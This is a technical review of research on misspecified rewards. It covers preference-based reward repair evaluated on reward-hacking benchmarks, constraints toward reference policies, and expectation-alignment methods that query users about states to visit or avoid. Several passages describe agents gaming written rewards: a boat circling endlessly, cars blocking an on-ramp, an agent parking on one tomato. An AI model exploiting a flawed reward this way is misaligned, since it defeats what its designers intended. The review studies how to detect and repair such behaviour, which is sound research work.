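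The algorithm can also stop correcting the reward too early. In the table, suppose the untried run is really worth 5 instead of 7, and another run is worth 6 under both rewards. Once the algorithm has lowered the hack's return, the agent adopts the run with a written return of 7. The person prefers this run to the reference run, as the written reward predicts, so the λ₁ term leaves the correction unchanged and the agent never tries the run that is really worth 6. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example and say that the method then needs explicit exploration beyond the two policies it normally compares.

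### Four reward-hacking benchmarks

The experiments used deliberately ordinary reference policies on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks from Pan and colleagues and on a harder layout of the tomato grid. The written rewards led to the hacks described earlier, such as cars blocking an on-ramp.

| Task | Source of the reference policy | Preferences per round (k²) |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Imitation of strategies that governments really used | 6,241 |
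| Insulin dosing | Imitation of a few runs by a standard automatic controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Imitation of a few runs by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Training on the intended reward with only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The team compared PBRR with five alternatives. One trained on the unrepaired written reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Two learned a whole reward from preferences, and two learned a correction by Cao and colleagues' method; one of each pair used the same penalty. An agent trained directly on the intended reward provided an upper benchmark.

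The main charts average three random seeds and scale the intended return so that the reference policy scores 0 and the agent trained on the intended reward scores 1. They show clearly whether a method beats the reference policy, but not how bad the worst failures were, because they cut off everything below −1.

After two updates to the reward, PBRR was well ahead of all five alternatives in the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. In traffic, it only matched the method that learned a whole reward without a penalty. At the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it always beat its reference policy. Its scores were also steadier than those of the other methods in every task except insulin. The other methods' scores often rose and fell between rounds, so a designer who couldn't measure the intended reward would not know when to stop.

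The tomato grid shows why learning from scratch can be so unsteady. The 1,800 preferences repeatedly favored runs that visited more tomato squares. From these, the method learned to reward entering a tomato square in itself, and its agent stayed on a single tomato. PBRR starts from a written reward that already credits each tomato only once, so it doesn't have to learn this from comparisons.

Three seeds are few for methods whose results vary so much. The latest version of the paper adds six seeds, mostly run for fewer rounds, for PBRR and the four alternatives that learn from preferences. It then averages the middle five of the nine results. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each of these alternatives in at least one round. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR once preferences began to arrive.

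The method needs fewer preferences than other methods, but still a large number. Two rounds take 722 answers in the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. At five seconds per answer, the upper end of what Christiano and colleagues measured for very short clips, the pandemic task would take more than 17 hours. Judging a complete lockdown policy would take much longer than judging a short clip. A person could reduce the work by sorting the runs from worst to best. All 6,241 pairs in a round of the pandemic task come from 158 runs, which would take about a thousand comparisons to sort.

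A program answered all the questions by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model under the intended reward. In the insulin task, it compared thirds of runs, each nearly a week long, because whole runs used too much memory. In the tomato grid, slightly noisier answers did not change the results, but performance declined when the researchers doubled the noise setting. Doubling it reduced the program's accuracy to 75 per cent on pairs it had judged correctly 90 per cent of the time.

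### Which parts of the method matter

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones produced the results. Replacing the three-part loss with the ordinary preference loss made scores lower and less stable in all four tasks. In the tomato grid, the algorithm failed as it did in the worked example. It raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, and the agent went to those and ignored the rest. Removing only the λ₁ term did the most harm in the pandemic task, and removing only the λ₂ term did the most harm in the insulin task. The other two tasks needed only one of the two terms.

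However, the three-part loss was not enough without the reference policy. When the researchers added this loss to Cao and colleagues' method, the method still needed more preferences than PBRR in every task except traffic. Several methods repaired the traffic reward easily, so that task gives little evidence that comparing the agent with a reference policy helps.

Surprisingly, the reference policy hardly needs to be acceptable, since performance was largely unchanged when a randomly initialised policy replaced it. The researchers conclude that what matters is how much of the task the reference policy covers that the agent's own policy does not, and that a random policy should be sufficient for many tasks. It would be sufficient in the boat race. A boat that chose between circling and finishing with equal probability would soon finish by chance, with an average intended return of about 9.5,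 so a person would prefer its runs to endless circling. In a task where random behaviour is worse than the hack, a person would prefer the hack, in agreement with the written reward, and the comparison would not expose it.

The researchers also tested written rewards that break the assumption that errors make the reward too high. The insulin reward already does so, because it penalises the cost of treatments that keep the patient healthy. In the tomato grid, they penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, and the method still came close to the best performance, although it needed more answers. In traffic, they removed the term that rewards speed, and one round was enough to repair the reward. Their pandemic variant, which cuts the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth, is a weaker test than they suggest, because a smaller penalty makes the written reward too high, as the method assumes.

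A repaired reward should also work for agents other than the one that helped repair it. New agents trained from different seeds performed nearly as well as possible in the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. Longer training did not hurt performance in the traffic task and improved it in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, performance eventually declined, probably because comparisons correct only the faults an agent has already found, and more training can uncover others. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited rewards that had seemed harmless with smaller ones.

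The researchers advise training the final agent for as many steps as the agents were trained during repair, which makes the repair specific to that amount of training. The insulin result also suggests that the repaired reward is still misspecified under the return-based definition.

### What the theorems cover

The paper proves two kinds of result, which apply to different versions of the algorithm. One is a bound on regret. Regret here is how far the two policies in each round fall short of the best policy, averaged over the two and summed over all rounds. After T rounds, regret grows no faster than roughly √T, so the bound on the average shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. This matches the bound for an earlier method that learns rewards from scratch, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features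 and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The version in this proof explores explicitly. It keeps a set of policies that could still be the best given the answers so far, and finds the pair in that set whose comparison would be most informative. It uses the trained policy and the reference policy only if both are in the set and their comparison is nearly as informative. A constant, C₁, determines how close it must be. Finding the set is impractical for complex rewards, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched the exploration off in the four benchmarks by setting C₁ to 0.

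The bound cannot hold for the version they tested there. That version runs the same reference policy in every round, so if that policy is worse than the best one, each round adds the same shortfall and the total grows in proportion to T. They tested the exploring version separately on three random problems with six states and three actions. Regret grew more slowly than √T, but only after they set the algorithm's margin of uncertainty far below the value in the theorem. With a wide margin, the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

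The other result, which does apply with C₁ at 0, is that if the best policy under the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the intended reward. The theorem measures a trajectory's regret by adding up how far each action fell short of the best action available at that moment. A doctor who chose the right dose would have no regret even if the patient did badly by chance.

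By definition, a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has zero regret under it, so none of the policy's trajectories has more regret than any reference trajectory. Since the repaired reward agrees with the person on every compared pair, the same order holds under the intended reward. Averaging over the trajectories then gives the same order for the policies' expected regret.

Each step needs strong assumptions. The answers must follow regret without any noise. The comparisons must cover every trajectory that either policy could produce, and the repaired reward must fit all the answers. The policy must also have stopped changing, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The benchmark experiments did not meet these conditions, because their answers were noisy and based on total reward. Human answers may follow neither regret nor total reward.

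Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues infer from this theorem that the repaired reward meets the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, under which two rewards must never rank policies in opposite order. But they apply the standard only to the final policy and the reference policy. If the reference policy were random, the guarantee would ensure only that the agent does no worse than chance.

### Staying close or correcting actions

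A designer with a reference policy could also leave the written reward alone and keep the agent close to that policy. The agent then maximises

J_w(π) − β · F(π, π_ref),

where J_w is the expected return under the written reward, F measures how far the policy π differs from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the constraint. Language-model training often measures the difference between the probabilities of individual actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan compare occupancy frequencies instead, meaning how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted.

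In a talk on this work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the constrained objective can provably increase the intended reward even though the designer has no access to it. He and his colleagues tested the approach in five environments, including training from human feedback, where it did better than the usual constraint on actions. The approach needs no preferences beyond any that went into the written reward.

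Its success depends on how close the good policies are to the reference run. In the earlier table, the hack has a written return of 10, the reference run 4 and the untried run 7. If the hack and the untried run are both at a distance of 1 from the reference run, β has to be above 6 to bring the hack's score below the reference run's. The untried run then scores below 7 − 6 = 1, so the agent copies the reference run. If the untried run is instead at a distance of 0.3, a β of 5 gives 5 for the hack, 4 for the reference run and 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 for the untried run, so the agent chooses the untried run.

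Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such a constraint fails when no good reference policy is available, because a strong constraint keeps the agent's behaviour mediocre and a weak one doesn't prevent the hack. In their benchmarks the constraint did worse than repair, even though they chose its distance measure and β using the intended reward, which a real designer couldn't do. Repair with a reference policy uses that policy only for comparison, so the agent can behave very differently from it.

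Alternatively, a person can show the agent what it should have done at a particular moment. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang et al., 2024) combines such corrections with a written reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the availability of corrective actions an additional assumption, which their method does not need. A correction is more specific than a preference because it identifies the faulty step, whereas a single preference about a week of insulin doses covers 1,920 steps. A correction also requires more knowledge, since someone who can see which of two patients fared better may not know what dose either should have had at three in the morning.

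## When the user is wrong about what the agent can do

Every repair described so far assumes that an intended reward exists and that the user's feedback is evidence about it. Mechergui and Sreedharan's expectation alignment framework does not make this assumption. Instead, the user starts with states that the agent should visit or avoid, then writes a reward that would produce the right behaviour if the user's model of what the agent's actions do and guess at how it plans were both correct.

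### From expectations to a reward

The framework splits an MDP into its reward and its domain, which is everything except the reward. D_H is the domain as the user imagines it (the human model), and D_R is the domain the agent plans with (the agent model). Both have the same states and starting state, but the same action can have different effects in each.

Expectations concern occupancy frequencies. Under policy π, the frequency of state s is

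x_π(s) = (1 − γ)[P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies of all the states add up to 1. In the boat race, γ is 0.95. If a boat that finishes stays finished, then finishing at once gives the racing state a frequency of 0.05 and the finished state 0.95. Endless circling gives them 1 and 0.

A single expectation is a set of states, a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1. A user who wants the agent to keep out of lava has the expectation ⟨{lava}, =, 0⟩, meaning that the total frequency of the lava states must equal 0. A user who wants the boat to finish might have ⟨{finished}, >, 0⟩, but this is a weak requirement, since a boat that circles a thousand times before finishing also meets it. Raising it to ⟨{finished}, ≥, 0.9⟩ would allow one lap of the buoy before the finish (a frequency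 of 0.95² = 0.90) but not two (0.86).

The user's expectation set E contains all such demands. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that the notation can express any ordering of how the agent should visit states, not that users have these numbers in mind. A user writes a reward instead of listing the demands because a reward can be much shorter. The list could also include things the user never thinks to mention, such as keeping a robot off the table when the user believes it can't jump.

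The last ingredient is a planning function, which takes a domain and a reward and returns the policies that the user thinks the agent might choose. Three definitions follow:

- A reward R is sufficient in the user's eyes if every policy that the user thinks the agent might choose, given D_H and R, satisfies every expectation in E when the user works out its effects in D_H.
- A sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for R in D_R fails at least one expectation there.
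- A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies every expectation in E when it runs in D_R.

Suppose the boat's designer believes that passing the buoy carries the boat on to the finish. In the designer's model, heading straight for the finish returns 10 and going by the buoy returns 1, so the written reward is sufficient. In the agent's model, passing the buoy leads back to the buoy. The reward is misspecified in this model because the optimal policy circles forever and never finishes.

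The written reward is only evidence about E. It is not part of the condition for an expectation-aligned policy, and the agent should not maximise it for its own sake.

### How this differs from comparing returns

Under expectation alignment, a policy either meets the expectations or fails them. Unlike the return-based definition, which measures how far a policy falls short, it can't be used to rank two policies that both fail.

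The difference between the two definitions matters when nothing the agent can do would satisfy the user. If the boat's engine is too weak to reach the finish, every sufficient reward is misspecified in Mechergui and Sreedharan's sense, and the agent should recognise that it can't succeed. Under the return-based definition, a reward that leads the agent to do as well as the weak engine allows needs no repair.

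A reward is also misspecified if two policies are equally good under it and one of them fails an expectation, since the agent might choose that one. The definition covers only rewards that the user would endorse in their own model. It therefore excludes typing errors, such as swapping two numbers, which Mechergui and Sreedharan list among the things their paper leaves out.

### The two switches

Their main example is the supervisor who wants the agent to end up in the safe state but has mixed up the two switches.

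| Switch | Where the supervisor thinks it leads | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Unsafe state | Safe state |
| Right | Safe state | Unsafe state |

The paper assigns a reward to each pair of a state and an action. The agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so the only rewards to set are r(left) and r(right). The supervisor accepts a reward function only if the right switch looks strictly better, which requires r(right) > r(left). But the agent ends up safe only if r(left) > r(right), so no choice of these rewards meets both conditions.

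This example proves the paper's Theorem 1, that for some combinations of human model, agent model and expectations, every reward the user would consider sufficient is misspecified for the agent. The expectations themselves, "reach the safe state, avoid the unsafe one", make sense in both models, and the agent satisfies them by pressing the left switch.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a true reward in this setting. They also say that the theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one reward that suits both the environment the designer had in mind and the real one.

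### Testing the argument

The example depends on where the reward is attached, which the paper does not discuss. If the supervisor could give 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for everything else, they would expect the agent to press the right-hand switch. The agent would press the left-hand one and arrive safely. The same reward would then be sufficient for the supervisor and correct for the agent, even though the supervisor would still be wrong about the switches.

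The same holds for a whole class of tasks. Suppose the user wants the agent to reach one goal state and stay out of some forbidden states, and each model has a policy that does so. Give the agent 1 for each step in the goal state and −M for each step in a forbidden state. A policy's return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the frequency of the goal minus M times the frequency of the forbidden states. With finitely many states and actions, there is some m > 0 such that every deterministic policy that enters a forbidden state in either model does so with frequency at least m. If M is greater than 1/m, all such policies have a negative return in that model. A policy that avoids the forbidden states and reaches the goal has a positive return, so every optimal policy meets the expectations in both models.

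Mechergui and Sreedharan's test tasks are of this kind, with one goal, some states to avoid, and rewards that depend only on the state. The conflict in Theorem 1 can't arise in these tasks as long as the user's expectations are achievable in both models.

The problem can arise elsewhere, even with rewards on states. In another example not from the paper, a night-patrol robot checks one of two doors. The owner wants each door to have some chance of a visit, so that burglars can't rely on either being unguarded. The expectations are ⟨{front}, >, 0⟩ and ⟨{back}, >, 0⟩. The owner believes the robot always picks a door at random, so any reward on the doors looks sufficient. In fact the robot can go to the front, go to the back, or pick at random with equal chances.

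If the front door is worth 10 and the back door 6, picking at random is worth 8 on average, so the robot goes to the front every night. If both are worth 8, all three options tie, and the robot may still go to the front every night. The average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so picking at random is never the only best choice. So every reward on the doors is misspecified, even though the robot could satisfy the owner by picking at random.

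Here a reward for an action would solve the problem, since the owner could pay the robot for picking at random. But that fails too if the owner is mistaken about which action does the picking. Suppose the robot has two buttons. The owner thinks that button 1 picks a door at random and button 2 sends the robot to the front. In fact button 1 sends it to the back and button 2 picks at random. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for pressing the buttons, and f and b the values of reaching the front and back doors. The owner accepts the reward only if

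r₁ + (f + b)/2 > r₂ + f,

and the robot behaves as the owner wants only if

r₂ + (f + b)/2 > r₁ + b.

Adding the two inequalities gives f + b > f + b, which is impossible. Theorem 1 is therefore true even when the reward can depend on both the action and the place where the robot ends up, as long as the reward is the sum of one term for each.

A reward for particular combinations of button and door would avoid this problem. For example, it could give 10 for reaching the front door by button 1 or the back door by button 2, and nothing otherwise. Picking at random would be worth 5 in either model, and the alternative would be worth nothing. But the owner believes the second combination can't happen, and the first can't happen in the robot's model, so only someone who knew both models would think of writing this reward.

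### Does one true reward exist?

A defender of intended rewards could reply that some reward will always work if it covers a rich enough description of what happens. For the patrol robot, the state could record how the robot chose its door, and "front door, chosen at random" could then earn more than "front door, chosen on purpose". Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly extend the state with a memory of earlier visits to express the expectation that an agent should visit states in a certain order.

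One could answer that such a reward, even if it exists, is little help to someone who would never write it. The supervisor with the two switches would consider a reward for pressing the right switch to be the true one already, because in the supervisor's model it produces exactly the behaviour they want. People also tend to write their idea of a solution into a reward. A supervisor who expects the right switch to lead to safety may well reward the agent for pressing it rather than for reaching safety.

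In the supervisor's model, pressing the right switch and reaching safety always happen together, so we can't tell from the written reward which of them matters. Expectation alignment resolves this by assuming that users care about states. Someone who thinks users have an intended reward could make the same assumption by considering only rewards on states, and would reach the same answer about the switches. For tasks with one goal and some states to avoid, the two views therefore differ mostly in terminology.

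Both require knowing what the user believes. If inverse reward design uses the agent's model to predict the training behaviour, it predicts that the agent will press the right switch and land in the unsafe state, and infers that the supervisor wanted that. If it uses the supervisor's model, it predicts that the agent will reach safety, and can then plan the way there with the correct switches. The example is a good argument against interpreting a reward through the agent's model alone, but it doesn't rule out inferring a reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan partly concede this, saying that recovering the user's reward is enough when it leads to the same occupancy frequencies in both models.

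Even when the user understands the agent perfectly, there are also tasks that no reward can capture if it depends only on the current situation. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that such tasks exist for each of three formal notions of a task. The existence of one true reward is therefore a substantial assumption even for this user.

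### The earlier version, with goals

Expectation alignment grew out of research on explanation. The position paper *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI* (Sreedharan and Kambhampati) had proposed adapting frameworks from explainable AI, in which an agent that surprises its user explains itself by addressing the differences between its model and the user's. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) instead used those differences to work out what the user had wanted.

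A simpler version of the problem has no rewards and no chance. A state is a list of facts that are true or false, the outcome of each action is certain, and the user states a goal by naming some facts that should be true at the end. People find goals easier to state than rewards, so if misalignment still occurs, the difficulty of writing a reward function can't be the whole explanation. A stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if some sequence of the agent's actions achieves the stated goal but not the true one.

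In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user hopes for good tea leaves, but the nearest ones are poor. The user also gives the robot a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the cupboard and make the tea. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders. It also can't exactly reproduce the final state the user expects, because that state includes having used the ladder. But it can simulate the plan in the user's model and list everything the user expected to be true at the end, which must include the true goal.

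According to the paper, asking the user "is tea all you need?" would fail because forgetting isn't the only reason users leave out parts of the goal. A user would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, because they can't imagine tea made any other way. They could still answer a direct question about water, so the robot asks about one fact at a time.

To estimate which facts matter to the user, the algorithm checks whether wanting a fact to be true would explain an otherwise wasteful plan. Suppose the user's plan takes five steps, but in the user's own model, plain tea needs only two. If tea with good leaves needs all five, then wanting good leaves explains the extra steps. The weight on a fact is e^(−βd), where d is the gap between the length of the user's plan and the shortest plan that includes the fact. With β = 1, good leaves get a weight of 1. Water, which the two-step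 plan also uses, gets e⁻³, or about 0.05. The user may still care a lot about water, but the method can't detect this from the plan's length because every plan for tea already includes water.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, with a program answering the questions. In 13 of them it asked nothing, because the robot could reproduce everything the user expected, including whatever the user really wanted. In the other 12, the average share of candidate facts it asked about ranged from 28 to 95 per cent. The saving was smallest in block-stacking problems, which had at most eight candidates. Much of the benefit therefore came from problems in which the user's false beliefs did not affect what the robot could achieve.

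A programming error in a reward function can misdirect an agent even when its designer understands the agent completely. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) therefore go too far when they write, in the published version of *Goal Alignment*, that the inability to model the robot correctly "lies at the heart of all value alignment problems".

### Later extensions

Both *Goal Alignment* and the paper on expectation alignment assume that the agent knows the user's model exactly. Tulli and colleagues assume only that the agent knows a set of models the user might have. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre on the way. The tourist mentions neither, because they don't know about the metro and think every route goes that way. The agent looks for such unavoidable states, or bottlenecks, in each possible user model.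 It then asks only as many questions about them as it needs to find a route that is certain to include what the tourist wanted, or to establish that there is none.

In three of four simulated environments on an eight-by-eight grid, this took about 3 questions on average, compared with about 12 for asking about every bottleneck. In the fourth, both approaches took about 3. A program again answered the questions, and each setting had only three runs.

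Another option is to change the environment so that the user's prediction becomes more accurate. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) aims to reduce the difference between the final state the user expects and the one the agent reaches. The permitted changes include the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. In the example of the supervisor with the two switches, an electrician could rewire the switches so that the reward the supervisor had already written would be correct.

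Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find a user's hidden goals. The models received the user's and the agent's descriptions of a planning problem, along with the user's plan and part of the user's goal, and had to name the complete goal. None of them asked questions unless instructed to. When they did question another language model playing the user, the results were mixed. The share of completely correct answers from Google's Gemma rose from 13 to 42 per cent on a block-stacking task. For Alibaba's Qwen, the share fell in four of the five tasks, including from 52 to 37 per cent on one about planetary rovers.

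After asking questions, Qwen included goals the user did not have in 36 per cent of its answers, up from 11 per cent before. The simulated user sometimes made false statements, which may partly explain the increase. At other times it simply listed the goals, which left little to infer. Sreedharan is an author of all three extensions, so none of them is an independent test of the framework.

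## Asking which states the user expected the agent to visit or avoid

An agent starts with only the written reward, so it must find out what its user expects. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for a common special case of expectation alignment, in which the user wants the agent to reach certain states and avoid others. The algorithm assumes that the human model is known and that the user expects the agent to follow an optimal policy.

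If the user considered the reward sufficient, every policy that is optimal in the human model must meet the user's expectations there. A state that any of these policies visits can't be forbidden, and a state that any of them misses can't be required. The agent can therefore draw up two lists:

- The possibly forbidden states are those that no optimal policy visits in the human model.
- The possibly required states are those that every optimal policy visits in the human model.

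The lists include every state the user cares about, and usually many others. The agent then looks for a policy that, in its own model, avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. Such a policy is certain to satisfy the user, so the agent can follow it without asking anything. It asks about individual states only when no such policy exists.

### The linear programs

Each step is a linear program, which makes a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while its variables obey linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems exactly. Here the variables x(s, a) are the occupancy frequencies with which the agent takes action a in state s, and x(s) is their sum over all actions. A set of non-negative numbers x(s, a) describes a real policy if, for every state s,

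x(s) = (1 − γ) · 1[s = s₀] + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s).

The term 1[s = s₀] is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ takes the agent from s′ to s. The equation makes the visits to a state match the arrivals there.

The first three programs use the human model's transition probabilities:

1. Maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where r is the written reward. Call the maximum V.
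2. For each state i, maximise x(i) while keeping Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = V, so that only optimal policies count. If the maximum is 0, state i is possibly forbidden.
3. For each state j, look for any solution with Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = V and x(j) = 0. If there is none, state j is possibly required.

The fourth program uses the agent's own model. It gives each listed state a slack variable d ≥ 0, which measures how far a policy falls short of the demand on that state:

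minimise Σ d, subject to x(i) = d_i for every possibly forbidden state i, and x(j) + d_j ≥ ε for every possibly required state j.

If the minimum is 0, the agent has a policy that satisfies both lists. Otherwise, the agent asks the user about a state whose slack is positive. If the user confirms the demand, it becomes strict (x(i) = 0 or x(j) ≥ ε). If the user says the state doesn't matter, the agent removes it from the list. The agent then solves the program again. It stops when it finds a policy, when no policy can meet the strict demands, or when it has no states left to ask about.

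The threshold ε must be a small positive number. The paper prints 0 instead, but every policy would meet that condition because visit frequencies are never negative. The threshold can also be too large. With γ = 0.95, a policy that passes through a state once, on step 20, visits it with a frequency of 0.05 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.018, so a threshold of 0.02 would count that state as missed.

### A blocked corridor

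For example, a small world might have four states: a start, a corridor, a flower bed and a goal. The written reward gives 1 for each step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The user thinks a fence closes off the far side of the flower bed, so the corridor is the only way to the goal. In fact there is no fence, rubble blocks the corridor, and the agent can reach the goal by crossing the flower bed.

In the human model, the optimal policy goes from the start through the corridor to the goal. These three states are possibly required, and the flower bed is possibly forbidden. No policy in the agent's model visits all three states and avoids the flower bed, because the agent can't enter the corridor.

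Let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.95. If the agent stays at the start forever, the corridor and the goal each fall short by 0.01, for a total slack of 0.02. The program finds a solution with less slack, in which the agent crosses the flower bed to reach the goal. Because the agent then stays at the goal, the goal's frequency is 19 times that of the flower bed, and a flower bed frequency of only 0.0005 is enough to bring the goal up to 0.01. The total slack is now 0.0105, from the corridor and the flower bed, so the agent asks about these two states. If it asks about the corridor first, the answers lead to the following results.

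| Must the agent visit the corridor? | Must it avoid the flower bed? | Must it visit the goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not asked | Not asked | The agent reports that no acceptable plan exists |
| No | No | Not asked | The agent crosses the flower bed to the goal |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent reports that no acceptable plan exists |
| No | Yes | No | The agent may stay at the start |

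The algorithm has to ask about the goal, even though the question sounds absurd, because the goal and the corridor are on the same list and nothing marks the goal as more important.

If ε were 0, as the paper prints it, staying at the start would satisfy the program, and the agent would stay there without asking anything. The agents in the paper's experiments did ask questions, so the code presumably uses a positive ε.

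The agent can still be inefficient with a positive threshold. Once the user has permitted the flower bed, the program accepts any policy that gives the goal a frequency of at least 0.01. One such policy waits at the start for almost 1,800 steps on average. The agent would need an additional rule, such as choosing the acceptable policy with the highest frequency at the goal.

### Results on small grids

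Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. The user wanted the agent to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states, and had a slightly wrong model of the grid. A program that knew the right answers replied to the questions. The table gives averages for the largest grids.

| Grid world | What the user is wrong about | Size | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the baseline |
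|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know of a movable walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | The obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the agent can use | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrains are | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

On the smallest grids (3 × 3 to 5 × 5), the agent asked an average of 1.4 to 3 questions and took 3 to 13 seconds.

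The paper compares these counts with the number of states, which is the most questions the agent could ask. An average of 14.25 questions for 121 states is good by that standard, but almost any sensible method would meet it. The fourth program minimises total slack, not the number of questions, so the agent could ask more than it needs to. A comparison with asking about the listed states in random order would have shown how many questions the program saves. The averages also come from few runs. The paper describes five random grids for each size, but five whole numbers can't average 14.25.

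The baseline in the table is a simplified form of inverse reward design. It assigns a high reward to every state that might be required and a negative reward to every state that might be forbidden, then plans in the agent's model. It leaves out the core of the original method, which is computing a posterior over rewards. It took less than a second, not counting the time to compute the lists, but its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

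These violations show that the lists are a poor guide without questions. They are little evidence about inverse reward design, because the baseline left out both its posterior and its cautious planning. The baseline also had to act on every grid, including any with no acceptable plan, where every policy violates an expectation. The questioning algorithm can report the problem on such grids. The paper does not report how many there were.

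### Asking about side effects

A second baseline did not solve any instance within 30 minutes. The method comes from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) and is for users who state a goal but don't list the side effects they would object to. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile.

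The method describes the world by features, such as the state of each carpet, door and box. The robot knows that it may change some features and must not change others. If it is unsure about a feature, it leaves that feature unchanged until the user permits the change.

To decide which features to ask about, the robot considers different ways of dividing the unknown features into permitted and forbidden ones, and finds the best policy for each, called a dominating policy. A feature is relevant only if a dominating policy changes it, so the robot need not ask about a box that none of these policies disturbs. The number of divisions doubles with each relevant feature, though the algorithm can skip many of them, including 11 of the 16 in the switch example.

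The robot may then ask one question about up to k features. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose the robot has a safe route worth 2 and may ask about one feature. A route over the carpet is worth 10 and a route through a closed door is worth 5. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 5 − 2 = 3, which happens if the user would have permitted only the door. If it asks about the door, it loses at most 10 − 2 = 8, which happens if the user would have permitted only the carpet, so it asks about the carpet. In 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, the algorithm matched the questions found by exhaustive search, and took less time as k grew.

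Mechergui and Sreedharan set k to 2 and marked every feature as unknown. They attribute the failure to the exponential number of dominating policies, and take it as evidence that methods of this kind require too much computation.

The comparison is unfair because the method is meant for a robot that already has a safe policy and could benefit from a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, point out that it doesn't apply when the robot has no safe policy at the start. The growth is exponential, but that may not explain the failure on the smallest maze, which has only nine cells. In the 2020 paper, even an exact method that planned every possible sequence of questions handled 14 unknown carpets in about 41 seconds per question.

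The 2020 paper also offers a faster algorithm, which would have been a more competitive baseline. It queries the user about one feature at a time until the robot either has a safe policy or can prove that none exists. A policy is safe once the user has permitted every change it makes, and no safe policy exists once each dominating policy makes at least one change the user has forbidden. The algorithm scores each feature by how much the user's answer is likely to advance either proof.

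For example, suppose two routes to the switch cross the same carpet, and one also needs a door while the other needs a box. The user would permit the carpet with probability 0.5, and the door and the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that starts with a feature the user is most likely to permit asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the carpet, it asks 1.7 on average, because a no about the carpet rules out both routes.

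On 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the algorithm needed almost as few questions as the exact method. It requires a probability for each feature but no human model. Mechergui and Sreedharan neither test nor cite the algorithm. Unlike a method limited to side effects, their own algorithm can discover that the user wanted the agent to pass through a state.

### What users think is unavoidable

In Tulli and colleagues' method, the agent asks only about bottlenecks, which are states that users leave unmentioned because they think every path to the goal goes through them. There can be infinitely many models the user might have, since the user could hold any beliefs about probabilities. But a bottleneck depends on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent can therefore replace each action that has several possible outcomes with a separate action for each outcome, which leaves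 only finitely many different models.

To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of these models, the agent attaches a large penalty to the state and a small reward to the goal. If the best achievable return is positive, some path reaches the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The candidates are the bottlenecks from all the models. The agent then works out which combinations of candidates it can visit on the way to the goal in its own model.

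The agent chooses its questions by expected cost. Let K be the bottlenecks the user has confirmed, B those still open, c the cost of a question and p the probability that the user wants state s. The expected cost of asking about s next is

Q(B, K, s) = c + p · V(B∖{s}, K∪{s}) + (1 − p) · V(B∖{s}, K).

V is the expected cost of the questions that remain. It is 0 if the agent can visit everything in B and K, since it then has a plan that is sure to satisfy the user. It is also 0 if the agent can't visit everything in K, since no plan can then satisfy the user. Otherwise V is the lowest Q among the states still open, and the agent asks about the state with that Q.

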